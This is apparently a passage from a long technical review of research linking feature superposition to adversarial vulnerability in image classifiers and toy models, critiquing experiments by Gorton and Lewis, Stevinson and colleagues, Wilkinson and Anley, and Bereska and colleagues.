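Gorton and Lewis used four versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally and three trained against L2 changes of size 1, 3 and 5 respectively. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues had already published these ImageNet networks for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which asks whether robust networks are a better starting point for other image tasks. Because the networks' activations differ in scale, Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations before training TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs had 8, 16 or 32 active elements and dictionaries eight times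 as wide as the layer.

The SAEs reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis conclude that robustness affects superposition in a real network. The only alternative they see is that something else about robust networks lowers the loss, and they say they have no hypothesis for what that could be.

A difference in SAE loss could also come from how evenly strength is spread across the features in each picture. For example, two networks could each have a layer with four perpendicular features and no superposition, and an SAE that may use two elements per picture. In the first network, all four features have a squared strength of 1 on every picture, so the SAE rebuilds two of them and misses half of the total. In the second, two features have a squared strength of 1.9 on any given picture and the other two have 0.1. The total is the same,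 but the SAE misses only 5% of it, so the loss is ten times lower. The strong features can vary from picture to picture, so standardising the activations doesn't remove the difference.

Robust training could plausibly have this effect because it discourages a network from using faint patterns, which may leave activations with a few strong features and little else. In a layer with superposition, dropping the faint features would also reduce the superposition, so both explanations would be true. But the loss alone doesn't show whether a layer has fewer overlapping features or simpler activations.

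Principal component analysis would be a useful control and takes little compute. It describes activations with perpendicular directions, so overlap between them can't affect how well it works. If the robust networks' activations were also easier to rebuild from a fixed number of principal components, much of the lower SAE loss would reflect simpler activations. If only the SAEs rebuilt them better, the evidence for reduced interference would be stronger.

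Gorton and Lewis anticipate this objection, arguing that a hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if someone can later think of another explanation. That is fair, but the other explanation here predates the result. Work by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features had already suggested in 2019 that robust networks rely on fewer faint patterns. One could have predicted more compact activations from that alone, so both accounts should share the credit. Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently, got less consistent results and found that adversarial training can increase the number of effective features.

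Robust networks can also be less accurate than ordinary ones on the dataset they were trained on, yet have features that are more useful on other images. In three of Salman and colleagues' comparisons, training against L2 changes of size 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 15 to 20 points. But when they froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the features, the best robust network reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for the best ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 81.2% and 60.1%. These differences could affect an SAE's loss in several ways.

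### Which network was it?

Gorton and Lewis name ResNet-18 as their network, but the layer widths they give, from 256 to 2,048, don't match it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced this family of networks, lists widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512 for the four stages of ResNet-18. The source code of the machine-learning library PyTorch has the same base widths. Stages of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 belong to ResNet-50 and the deeper versions. Salman and colleagues trained both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, so either the stated widths are wrong or the experiment used a different network from the one named.

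The main comparison probably holds either way, as long as all four robustness levels used the same architecture. The mismatch matters more for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or interpret its numbers. A dictionary eight times as wide as the last stage has 4,096 elements for ResNet-18 and 16,384 for ResNet-50. The architecture also affects how much superposition we should expect. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 has to read ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, so the class directions cannot all be perpendicular. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, which is enough for all of them to be perpendicular.

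### More active elements under attack

Gorton and Lewis also used the SAEs to compare L0, the number of active dictionary elements, on clean and attacked pictures. They reason that if attacks exploit interference, attacked pictures should activate more features, because an attacker can use each disturbed feature to disturb others in later layers.

In the last layer, PGD raised L0 from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8, while the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues left it at about 128. Gorton and Lewis corrected their L0 figure in September 2025, and descriptions of the result differ. In one, L0 doubles after the first block, rises by half after the second, and increases by two to four times after the third, "depending on attack type". An increase of at least two times for both attacks is hard to reconcile with the one-step attack's rise from 126 to about 128, so anyone who cites the result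 should give the counts for each attack separately.

(Counts this high can't come from one activation vector in the TopK SAEs described above, which use at most 32 elements. They must come from an SAE without such a limit or combine several positions in the picture, and the two would measure somewhat different things.)

The rise under PGD fits the hypothesis, but there are also less interesting reasons to expect it. An SAE learns its dictionary from clean images, so any unusual activations may take more elements to describe. Larger activations can also increase the number of active elements. Suppose an element is active when its reading exceeds 1, and four elements have readings of 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so only one is active. If the activations double in size but keep their direction, the readings become 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, and three elements are active. PGD takes many steps to push the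 network towards a confident wrong answer, which may well enlarge the activations in the last layer.

Comparing PGD with random changes that move the activations equally far would show whether the rise depends on the direction of the attack. Rescaling the attacked activations to their clean size before counting would also show this.

The interpretation of the one-step result depends on how often that attack succeeded. If it made the network misclassify most images, then an attack can succeed without activating many extra features, and a higher L0 is not common to all successful attacks. If it mostly failed, its low L0 is little evidence of how successful attacks work. Comparing L0 only on the images that each attack got the network to misclassify would be more informative than averaging over all images.

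### What superposition would explain

Gorton and Lewis also argue on theoretical grounds that superposition can explain a range of known facts about adversarial examples, extending the list that Elhage and colleagues drew up in 2022. Experiments support some of these explanations, while others are only consistent with what researchers already knew.

The explanation for why adversarial examples exist is the best tested, at least in toy models, where those with more interference are more vulnerable. In real networks, there are several competing explanations.

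The explanation for the loss of clean accuracy in robust networks has partial support, since the adversarially trained toy models did represent fewer features. Salman and colleagues also found a result that fits it, though they were not testing it. As they made networks wider, the ordinary ones stopped improving on new image tasks, while the robust ones kept improving. A network that cannot let its features overlap needs more dimensions to store them, so it should benefit more from extra width. But robust networks might need more capacity for other reasons, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict because of the data alone. If superposition is the cause, a network with a dimension for every feature it needs should lose no clean accuracy when trained to be robust, but nobody can yet check this in a real network.

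The lower SAE loss comes closest to testing whether robust networks are easier to interpret, but it does so only indirectly, because an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately without its elements being easier for people to understand. Gorton and Lewis did not score the elements for meaning. Robust training can also make gradients easier to interpret when there is no superposition to reduce, as in Ilyas and colleagues' linear classifier.

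Adversarial perturbations usually look like noise to people. If superposition is the cause, the perturbation is the sum of small changes to many unrelated features, each too faint to recognise. The rise in L0 under PGD doesn't establish this, because a count of active elements doesn't show that they were unrelated to the target or that changing them fooled the network.

Superposition can explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another only if both networks arrange their features in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis did not test this. Toy models are well suited to testing it because one can compare the arrangements directly and see whether attacks transfer between models that share one. Stevinson and colleagues later did this.

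The hardest result to explain comes from Ilyas and colleagues, whose title the paper's own title plays on. They perturbed images of dogs to make one network classify them as cats, then trained a second network on those images with the label "cat". The second network learned to recognise real cats. If the perturbations only exploited accidental overlaps in the first network, they should have taught the second nothing about cats.

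Superposition can explain the result if the overlaps are not accidental. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Features that usually occur together are perpendicular when there is room and side by side when there isn't. Suppose "wheels" points away from "cat", because cats rarely have wheels. An attacker can then make the network more likely to classify a picture as a cat by slightly reducing the picture's evidence for wheels. A second network trained on such pictures would learn to associate less evidence for wheels with "cat", an association that also holds in real photographs.

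If this explanation is right, the two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. The perturbation would work through interference, as Gorton and Lewis propose, and would also consist of faint patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues propose. The explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by repeating the experiment with mislabelled examples in a toy classifier whose features are known, and checking whether the second model learns the features that overlapped with the target in the first.

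### The missing experiment

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples, because nobody had a way to change it directly in a real network. They describe their results as compatible with several causes but still consider superposition a major factor. The toy experiments make that a reasonable hypothesis, but the ImageNet experiment adds less support than it seems to, because it changes robustness rather than superposition. A network could become robust by losing its faint, easily reversed patterns, and its features could then overlap less because there are fewer of them to store. In that case, superposition would fall in every robust network, but reducing it by another method might still do little against an attacker.

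The same gap affects the trade-off that Gorton and Lewis infer from their hypothesis. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger sparse one, so if it is the primary cause of adversarial examples, a network of a given size must give up some of that advantage to become robust. They call this trade-off unavoidable and add that interpretability and robustness research would then have closely related goals. Both conclusions depend on superposition being the primary cause. If interference is one weakness among several, a network could give up much of its capacity and still be easy to attack through the others.

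## October 2025 to mid-2026: predicting attacks from feature geometry

If interference causes adversarial examples, someone who knows how a network arranges its features should be able to predict an attack before running it. Elhage and colleagues had calculated attacks from the weights of their toy models, but those models only reconstructed their inputs, so an attack could not cause a misclassification. Stevinson and colleagues extended the idea to classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a preprint posted in October 2025. They presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

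### Reading interference from the last layer

In most layers nobody knows the feature directions, which is why Gorton and Lewis had to use SAE loss as a proxy for superposition. The last layer of a classifier is an exception. It takes the activations *h* and computes a score for each class, called a logit:

*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The weight vector *w*ₖ is therefore the direction the network uses to detect class *k*, and we know what it represents because the class has a name. If the vectors for "cat" and "car" are not perpendicular, moving *h* along one also changes the logit for the other. Anyone with the weights can calculate this interference from the vectors' dot products, without training an SAE.

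The last layer's weights show only which direction in *h* the classifier uses to score "cat". The earlier layers determine whether evidence for cats also enters *h* along that direction. The two directions matched in the small classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, but they may match only roughly in an image network. The last layer's weights also give no information about interference in earlier layers.

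### The best attack on a linear classifier

The small classifiers are linear. The input *x* lists the evidence for each class, an encoder compresses it to *h* = *W*ₑ*x*, and the logits are *w*ₖ · *h*. Suppose the classifier answers *j* and an attacker wants it to answer *k*. Proposition 1 in the preprint states that among all changes *δ* of L2 size *ε*, the one that raises *z*ₖ − *z*ⱼ the most is proportional to

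*W*ₑᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ).

The proof is short. The change *δ* moves *h* by *W*ₑ*δ*, so it raises *z*ₖ − *z*ⱼ by

(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · *W*ₑ*δ* = [*W*ₑᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)] · *δ*.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that limit only when they point in the same direction. The best *δ* therefore points in the same direction as the vector in square brackets. It raises *z*ₖ − *z*ⱼ by *ε* times that vector's length, so the smallest change that produces a tie has a length equal to the current gap between the logits divided by the vector's length.

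Column *i* of *W*ₑ, written *v*ᵢ, is the direction in which the encoder stores input *i*. The best attack changes input *i* in proportion to *v*ᵢ · (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ). It raises inputs that overlap more with the target class than with the current one, lowers those that overlap more with the current class, and leaves unchanged those that overlap equally with both.

### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier stores four classes in two dimensions, with cat at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1), car at (−1, 0) and boat at (0, −1), and uses the same directions to read them. A picture contains evidence of 1 for cat, 0.5 for dog, and 0.2 each for car and boat. The activations are (0.8, 0.3), and the classifier correctly outputs "cat".

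To turn the answer into "dog", the attacker needs *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ = (−1, 1). Multiplying by *W*ₑᵀ gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), so the best attack adds equal amounts of dog and car and removes equal amounts of cat and boat. This vector has length 2 and the logits are 0.5 apart, so the attacker reaches a tie with a change of L2 size 0.25:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
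| Logits before | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Evidence after | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Logits after | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |

The logits are tied, but the picture still contains much more evidence for a cat than for a dog. A slightly larger change makes the classifier answer "dog". The evidence for dog equals the evidence for cat only when the change reaches size 0.5, so any change between 0.25 and 0.5 produces an adversarial example.

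With four perpendicular directions, the best attack moves along (−1, 1, 0, 0), and a change of size 0.354 produces a tie. The evidence is then 0.75 for both cat and dog, so the correct answer is also a tie. The ratio of the two sizes is √2, which is the factor √(*M*/*d*) from the earlier toy model.

An attacker can also produce a tie in the compressed classifier without changing the evidence for cat or dog, by adding 0.3 to car and removing the 0.2 of boat. This change has size 0.36, and the picture still has twice as much evidence for cat as for dog.

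Vulnerability also depends on which classes are neighbours. Cat and car point in opposite directions, so the best attack from cat to car is (−2, 0, 2, 0), which leaves the dog and boat logits unchanged. But along this path the prediction changes to "dog" first, at size 0.354, because dog's logit stays at 0.3 while cat's falls. The preprint mentions such intervening classes as a reason why PGD, which recalculates the gradient at every step, may take a less direct route than the attack in Proposition 1.

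### Overlap that does no harm

The formula also shows that features can overlap without creating any vulnerability. Take the 120-degree star of fur, wheels and water again, and treat the three features as classes. The logit for fur is

*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃ = 1.5*x*₁ − ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃).

The last term is the same for all three classes, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest logit. An attacker can lower the reading for fur by adding wheels and water, but the classifier only compares readings, and the comparison stays correct. This arrangement meets the usual definition of superposition because it represents three sparse features in two dimensions, but it has no adversarial examples.

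The accuracy figures in the preprint fit this. With two dimensions and every input active, classifiers for three classes were 100% accurate, while those for four classes were only 67% accurate. More generally, *k* classes fit into *k* − 1 dimensions with equal angles between them, so ten classes need only nine dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but for classifiers the overlaps must also be unequal. Counting features per dimension doesn't show whether they are.

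### Testing the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task. The input has several numbers for each class, each often zero and otherwise between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. They count an attack as successful only if it leaves the correct class unchanged.

They then compared the changes PGD found with those that Proposition 1 predicts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored about 0.

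This close match is less surprising than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient of the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss in a linear classifier, that gradient is

*W*ₑᵀ Σ *p*ₖ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ), summing over all classes *k*,

where *j* is the correct class and *p*ₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to class *k*. This is a weighted average of the directions in Proposition 1. If only one wrong class is a serious rival, PGD and the formula must nearly agree. With more classes there are more rivals to average over, which may be why the similarity falls to 0.92.

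The match would also be close in a classifier without interference, because the formula doesn't require the directions to overlap. It confirms that one can calculate attacks from a linear classifier's weights. Showing that interference makes attacks possible requires comparing classifiers with different amounts of interference.

The preprint reports three such comparisons. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, PGD found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When it had two dimensions, adding classes made it easier to attack. With a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy fell from 100% for two classes to 88.1% for four, 75.4% for six and 56.3% for eight. In the third comparison, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between two other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

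(One set of figures needs an explanation. With four classes, robust accuracy was 99.4% at a budget of 0.5, higher than at 0.1. A perfect attack can't do worse with a larger budget, because it can always make the smaller change. Probably the larger changes often altered the correct class too, so they no longer counted as adversarial examples.)

### What the zero depends on

Once training has found perpendicular directions of equal length, each logit is proportional to the total evidence for its class. The classifier then always ranks the classes correctly, so the result must be zero in 1,000. Interference can therefore explain every adversarial example in this task, and the task cleanly demonstrates that the mechanism can work.

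The result is certain, though, only because the evidence defines the label in this task. If the inputs also included patterns that merely accompany the label, like the faint tint, and the classifier learned to use them, adversarial examples would return even with perpendicular directions. Ilyas and colleagues found such patterns in photographs, so we can't expect an image classifier without interference to get near zero.

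A useful next experiment would add inputs of this kind to the artificial task and vary their strength and the number of dimensions separately. This would show how much robustness a network gains from less interference when it can also rely on fragile features, a setting much closer to that of a real network.

### Why attacks transfer

Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because the data shape how networks arrange their features. When two features often occur together, a network can reduce errors by storing them so that they interfere little with each other. If the data contain strong patterns of this kind, independently trained networks should arrange their features similarly, and the same attacks should work on them.

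The four-class example shows how much the arrangement matters. A second classifier could swap car and boat, putting boat at (−1, 0) and car at (0, −1). It gives the same activations as the first classifier for the original picture, (0.8, 0.3), because car and boat have equal evidence. The first classifier's attack with size 0.4 changes the evidence to (0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0). This moves the first classifier's activations to (0.4, 0.7), and it answers "dog". The second classifier's activations stay at (0.8, 0.3), because the change to boat cancels the change to cat, and the change to car cancels the change to dog.

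To test this explanation, the team trained classifiers on three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs varied independently. In the second, inputs from paired classes became active together. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and each class tended to be active with its neighbours. The team then correlated the angles between features across separately trained classifiers to measure how similar their arrangements were. For seven classes in two dimensions, the correlation was 0.23 with independent data, and 18% of attacks transferred. These figures rose to 0.47 and 32% with pairs, and to 0.88 and 94% with the cycle.

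With four classes, 98.5% of attacks transferred with cyclic data and only 9.8% with independent data. A general weakness in the classifiers trained on cyclic data can't explain that gap, because the two kinds of classifier were almost equally robust, with robust accuracies of 88.7% and 88.1%. The classifiers trained on cyclic data were easier to fool with six classes and a budget of 0.1, where their robust accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 75.4% for independent data.

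The explanation is also less specific to superposition than it seems. Two of these linear classifiers compute the same function if their features differ only by a rotation, so an attack on one must work on the other. High accuracy on clean data does not determine the angles between features. All the classifiers were over 95% accurate on clean data, but they agreed on unusual inputs only if correlations in the data had arranged their features in the same way.

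This offers an answer to a problem that Gorton and Lewis left open, because it shows how separately trained networks could come to share overlaps that look accidental. The other common explanation, that networks learn the same non-robust features from the same photographs, could also be partly right. An artificial task without non-robust features can't show how much each mechanism contributes.

### Squeezing an image classifier

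For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They froze each network and replaced its last layer with a bottleneck, which compresses the activations to 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions and then computes the ten logits. Ten dimensions are enough for every class to have its own perpendicular direction, while two force the classes to overlap heavily.

In the abstract of the conference version, Stevinson and colleagues report that successful attacks on image classifiers have the structure that their mechanism predicts.

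But the structure of an attack does not show how easily it succeeds. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, every attack has to move the activations within a plane, and that movement changes all ten logits according to the angles between the classes, whatever weakness the attacker used. If an earlier layer's response to a faint texture makes a cat look like a dog, the logits of the other eight classes will still shift according to the same angles. Attacks should therefore match the geometry even if interference in the last layer did not help make them possible.

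To find out whether interference makes attacks easier, we have to look at robust accuracy, which the preprint gives in an appendix. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that survived an L∞ attack, and the share of attacks that transferred to another network with the same width at the larger budget:

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Survive budget 0.01 | Survive budget 0.05 | Transfer at 0.05 |
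|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 4.9% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 6.7% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 10.5% | 25.4% |

Compression made the classifiers easier to attack at the smaller budget. Attacks reversed 38% of the correct answers with two dimensions and 18% with ten, so giving every class its own dimension prevented about half of the successful attacks. At the larger budget, attacks reversed 95% with two dimensions and 89.5% with ten, and at a budget of 0.1 they reversed almost all correct answers at any width. Classifiers whose last layer has little interference are therefore still very easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues saw similar trends with a ResNet-18, whose robust accuracy fell slightly faster than the transformer's at the same budgets.

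Even the difference at the smaller budget may not come entirely from interference. The two-dimensional classifier gets almost half of the clean pictures wrong, so many of the pictures it gets right probably lie close to a decision boundary, where any attack needs only a small change. Counting only the originally correct answers doesn't remove this problem. One could check by comparing pictures with equal initial gaps between their two highest logits, measured relative to how far the same small change can move those logits.

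The transfer results support the same conclusion. Attacks transferred more often between compressed networks, as the theory predicts, but a quarter of them still transferred when the last layer had enough room for the classes not to overlap. Most of the transfer therefore remains even when no overlap is forced.

The preprint also finds that compression again makes networks easier to fool under L2 attacks. At the largest L2 budget, 5.0, the networks kept between 30% and 43% of their correct answers. These figures are far too high, because an L∞ change of 0.05 to a CIFAR picture has an L2 size of at most 2.77. An attacker with an L2 budget of 5.0 could therefore use the same changes that left the networks with only 5% to 11% of their correct answers in the L∞ attack. The L2 attack was probably weaker because of its step size. It took 100 steps of length 0.01, so it could move at most 1.0 from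 its starting point, whatever the budget.

Superposition may still matter in image classifiers. The experiment removes forced overlap only between ten class directions in the last layer, and the frozen layers before it may hold thousands of overlapping features that an attacker can exploit. The results do show that fixing interference in the last layer, where we can measure it best, adds little robustness except against the smallest attacks. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have interference between unknown features in many layers, and that their own experiments engineer it in a simple setting.

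The shared geometry disappeared when they started from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures. The fine-tuned network was almost perfect on CIFAR-10, and the class directions in its bottleneck were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 put classes they confused, such as cats and dogs, close together. If the theory is right, attacks should transfer less well between the fine-tuned networks' bottlenecks, but the preprint doesn't report that test.

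### Vulnerable without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. In the preprint, they argue that it isn't necessary using a small network that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

Each input number is a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and zeros elsewhere. The network learns to turn each number into angles at about seven different frequencies. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle, adds the angles for the two numbers, and picks the answer that fits at every frequency. The sines and cosines have perpendicular directions, so they do not interfere.

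An attacker can add small wave-shaped changes across all 113 entries that represent one number. If the waves match the speeds of the network's clocks, they shift several angles at once and change the answer. The researchers built such attacks by hand from their understanding of the network. For 0 + 0, their attack needed an L2 size of 0.22, close to PGD's 0.17. Changing a single entry took 0.97, and random noise took 2.04. Attacks never transferred to networks that had learned different clock speeds.

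Whether this network is free of superposition depends on what we count as its features. Stevinson and colleagues count the sines and cosines, about fourteen for each number. But we could also count the 113 possible inputs, as in their artificial classification task, where each input is a feature. The encoder squeezes these inputs into far fewer dimensions, so their representations must overlap, and only one input is active at a time. With this count, the attack looks like the one Elhage and colleagues described, in which many small changes to other features add up.

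Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s is better evidence that superposition isn't necessary for adversarial vulnerability, because the classifier had no hidden layer. That conclusion holds whatever we decide about the clocks.

The same experiment also shows that a network with readable features can still be vulnerable, and that understanding those features can help an attacker. The team designed a nearly optimal attack using their knowledge of which features the network used and how it combined them. Training the network to withstand small L∞ attacks raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 85% at a perturbation size of 0.005, but larger attacks still worked by disturbing the same clocks.

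### Sparse autoencoders on attacked pictures

Class directions are easy to read from the weights, but most interference in a large network must involve features without labels. Stevinson and colleagues suggest finding these features with SAEs, and their preprint reports preliminary results for CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. They created 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked pictures, using an L∞ budget of 0.02 for the attacks, and inserted an existing SAE into one layer at a time. The SAEs had 49,152 elements for 768 dimensions.

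A check of whether the SAEs still captured what mattered on attacked pictures also serves as a small test of SAEs as a defence. It used pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. Passing the activations through an SAE in layer 2, 5 or 8 restored the right answer for only 1% or 2% of the attacked pictures. Doing so in layer 11 restored the right answer for 11%, but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 100% to 86%.

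This is a poor result for a defence, especially since the attacks were made for the model without the SAE. An attacker who took the SAE into account could do at least as well. In the language-model experiments, by contrast, inserting an SAE defeated many transferred jailbreak suffixes. The image SAEs reconstructed enough of the activations in the earlier layers to keep clean accuracy at 99%, and they evidently reconstructed most of the attack as well. This would be expected if protection comes mainly from reconstruction error.

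### An attack drawn by hand

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, a study from the security company NCC Group, Wilkinson and Anley examine how an attacker could exploit interference between features. They trained a network with a hidden layer of 128 neurons on handwritten digits, using a penalty that kept most of those neurons inactive. Most of the neurons still in use responded to only one digit, or to one much more than the others.

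The same classifier received these neurons' activations either directly or after they were compressed to two dimensions and then recovered, as in the toy models. On ordinary digits, it was 95.8% accurate with the direct activations and 94.3% with the recovered ones.

In the two-dimensional space, the features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley therefore combined parts of a 3 and a 0 in an image drawn by hand, using only black and white pixels. Only features for 3 and 0 became active in the hidden layer. After compression, their sum pointed towards 5, and the classifier classified the image as a 5. Its highest score by the direct route was for 3.

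The two routes share the same neurons and the same final classifier, so only the compression can explain the different answers. The mostly monosemantic neurons represented the picture fairly accurately, but the network still got it wrong because a later layer mixed them up. These neurons also made the attack easier to design, since Wilkinson and Anley could view each neuron's weights as a picture and see what to draw. Making one layer monosemantic does not protect the network if another layer forces its features to overlap.

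The drawing is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it is a new picture rather than a slight change to an existing one, and because the correct label for a mixture of 3 and 0 is unclear. Wilkinson and Anley do not claim that their method explains ordinary adversarial perturbations.

They also used an SAE for Gemma 2 to look for signs that larger models could be vulnerable to such attacks. On average, the direction of a dictionary element had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with its closest neighbour and 0.25 with its 27th closest. They calculate that activating any four of those 27 neighbours could raise an element's reading as much as the feature itself would. Some of the neighbours are probably close because their meanings are related, and triggering the element through those would be less surprising. They did not try an attack on a language model, and it is unclear how an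 attacker would get one to activate four unrelated features at the same position in a text.

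## December 2025 to September 2026: does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference between features makes networks easy to attack, training a network to resist attacks should reduce that interference. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in toy models and, judging by SAE loss, in image classifiers. In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues published a study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that measured superposition differently. They found that adversarial training reduces superposition in some networks and increases it in others, and they say in the abstract that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. Whether the finding contradicts that hypothesis depends on what their measure counts.

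### Counting effective features

The measure starts from an SAE trained on one layer. For each dictionary element *i*, Bereska and colleagues add up its activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all elements:

*p*ᵢ = Σₛ |*z*ᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |*z*ⱼₛ|,

where *z*ᵢₛ is the activation of element *i* on input *s*. The shares *p*ᵢ add up to 1, so one can compute their entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

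The number of effective features is *F* = e^*H*, and superposition is measured as *F*/*N* for a layer with *N* neurons. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that the layer represents more features than it can without interference. In convolutional layers, *N* is the number of channels, and each position in an image counts as a separate input.

If *n* elements have equal shares, *H* is ln *n* and *F* is *n*. Unequal shares make *F* lower. Suppose a layer has three neurons and its SAE has four active elements, for fur, wheels, water and grass. If each has a quarter of the total activation, *F* is 4 and *F*/*N* is 1.33. If fur has 70% and the others have 10% each, *H* is 0.94, *F* is 2.56 and *F*/*N* is 0.85.

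The four directions can be the same in both cases, and four directions in three dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so a layer can have overlapping features and still score below 1. Bereska and colleagues describe *F* as the minimum number of neurons needed to carry the features without interference, but here that number is four, whatever the shares. The measure fell by more than a third between the two cases, although no feature was removed and no angle changed, because it depends on how evenly the network uses its features and not on the angles between them.

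A value above 1 is more informative. *F* can't exceed the number of elements that are ever active, so if *F* is larger than *N*, more than *N* elements are in use and some of their directions must overlap. Those elements may not match the network's own features, because an SAE may split one feature into several elements. Shi and colleagues instead define superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

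### How far to trust the count

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that represent 20 features with 5 neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They calculated superposition from each model's weights, then estimated it again from an SAE with 40 elements, as one would have to in a real network. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. When they applied the older measure, features per dimension, to the SAE's weights, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, but the correct values were between 1 and 4.

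A high correlation shows that the SAE ranks toy models in roughly the right order, but not that 1 is the right boundary in a real network, or that the measure would track superposition if something other than sparsity changed it.

The count also depends on the SAE's settings. Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the width of a 64-neuron layer, in a network trained on a small logical task where they could bound the number of meaningful features. With an L1 constant of 0.1 or more, *F* levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. With 0.01, *F* kept growing because the SAE split features into ever finer pieces. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings and not reading *F* as a literal number of features.

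A comparison may be unfair even with identical SAE settings if the activations differ in size. For a single element of unit length, the L1 penalty removes any feature weaker than *λ*/2, which is 0.05 for the constant of 0.1 that Bereska and colleagues used in their adversarial experiments. Suppose a layer has ten perpendicular features that are active equally often, two at strength 1 and eight at strength 0.04. The SAE drops the eight weak ones, so *F* is 2. If all activations become five times as large, the weak features pass the threshold and *F* rises to 3.3, though the layer still represents the same features. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations to avoid this problem, but Bereska and colleagues, who list their SAE settings in detail, don't mention doing this.

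Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and earlier work had found that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because spreading a feature over several neurons protects it. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also reduces the number of effective features, by up to 50%. Their explanation is that storing each feature redundantly leaves room for fewer of them. If so, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic but lowers superposition, so researchers could use it to test which of the two affects robustness.

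### What adversarial training did to the count

Bereska and colleagues trained three kinds of networks with PGD. Fully connected networks and small convolutional networks learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. Versions of ResNet-18 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. The simplest networks had one hidden layer with 8 to 512 neurons or 8 to 64 convolutional filters, and the ResNets ranged from a quarter to twice the normal width. Each layer's SAE had four times as many elements as the layer had neurons.

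They tested three hypotheses:

- Adversarial training reduces the number of effective features everywhere, as the superposition account seems to predict.
- Harder tasks shift its effect from adding features towards removing them.
- Wider networks shift its effect from removing features towards adding them.

The results contradict the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition in every case, and support the other two predictions. Networks trained on two classes gained features as the perturbation budget *ε* rose from 0 to 0.3, at most doubling their number, while those trained on ten classes lost up to 60%. With three classes, the number of features often rose at *ε* = 0.1, then fell below its starting point at 0.3. Losses were larger for images of clothing, which are harder to classify than digits. Among the networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 neurons or filters lost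 features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes.

In ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half and left it about the same in the middle layers. The deep layers gained up to four times their original number, but they gained none in a network a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads a network with spare capacity to add "defensive" features and a network short of capacity to drop features. One possibility they suggest is that early layers respond to fine patterns that an attacker can easily change, so adversarial training removes those, while deep layers represent more meaningful properties that are safer to elaborate. They did not check what the added features represent.

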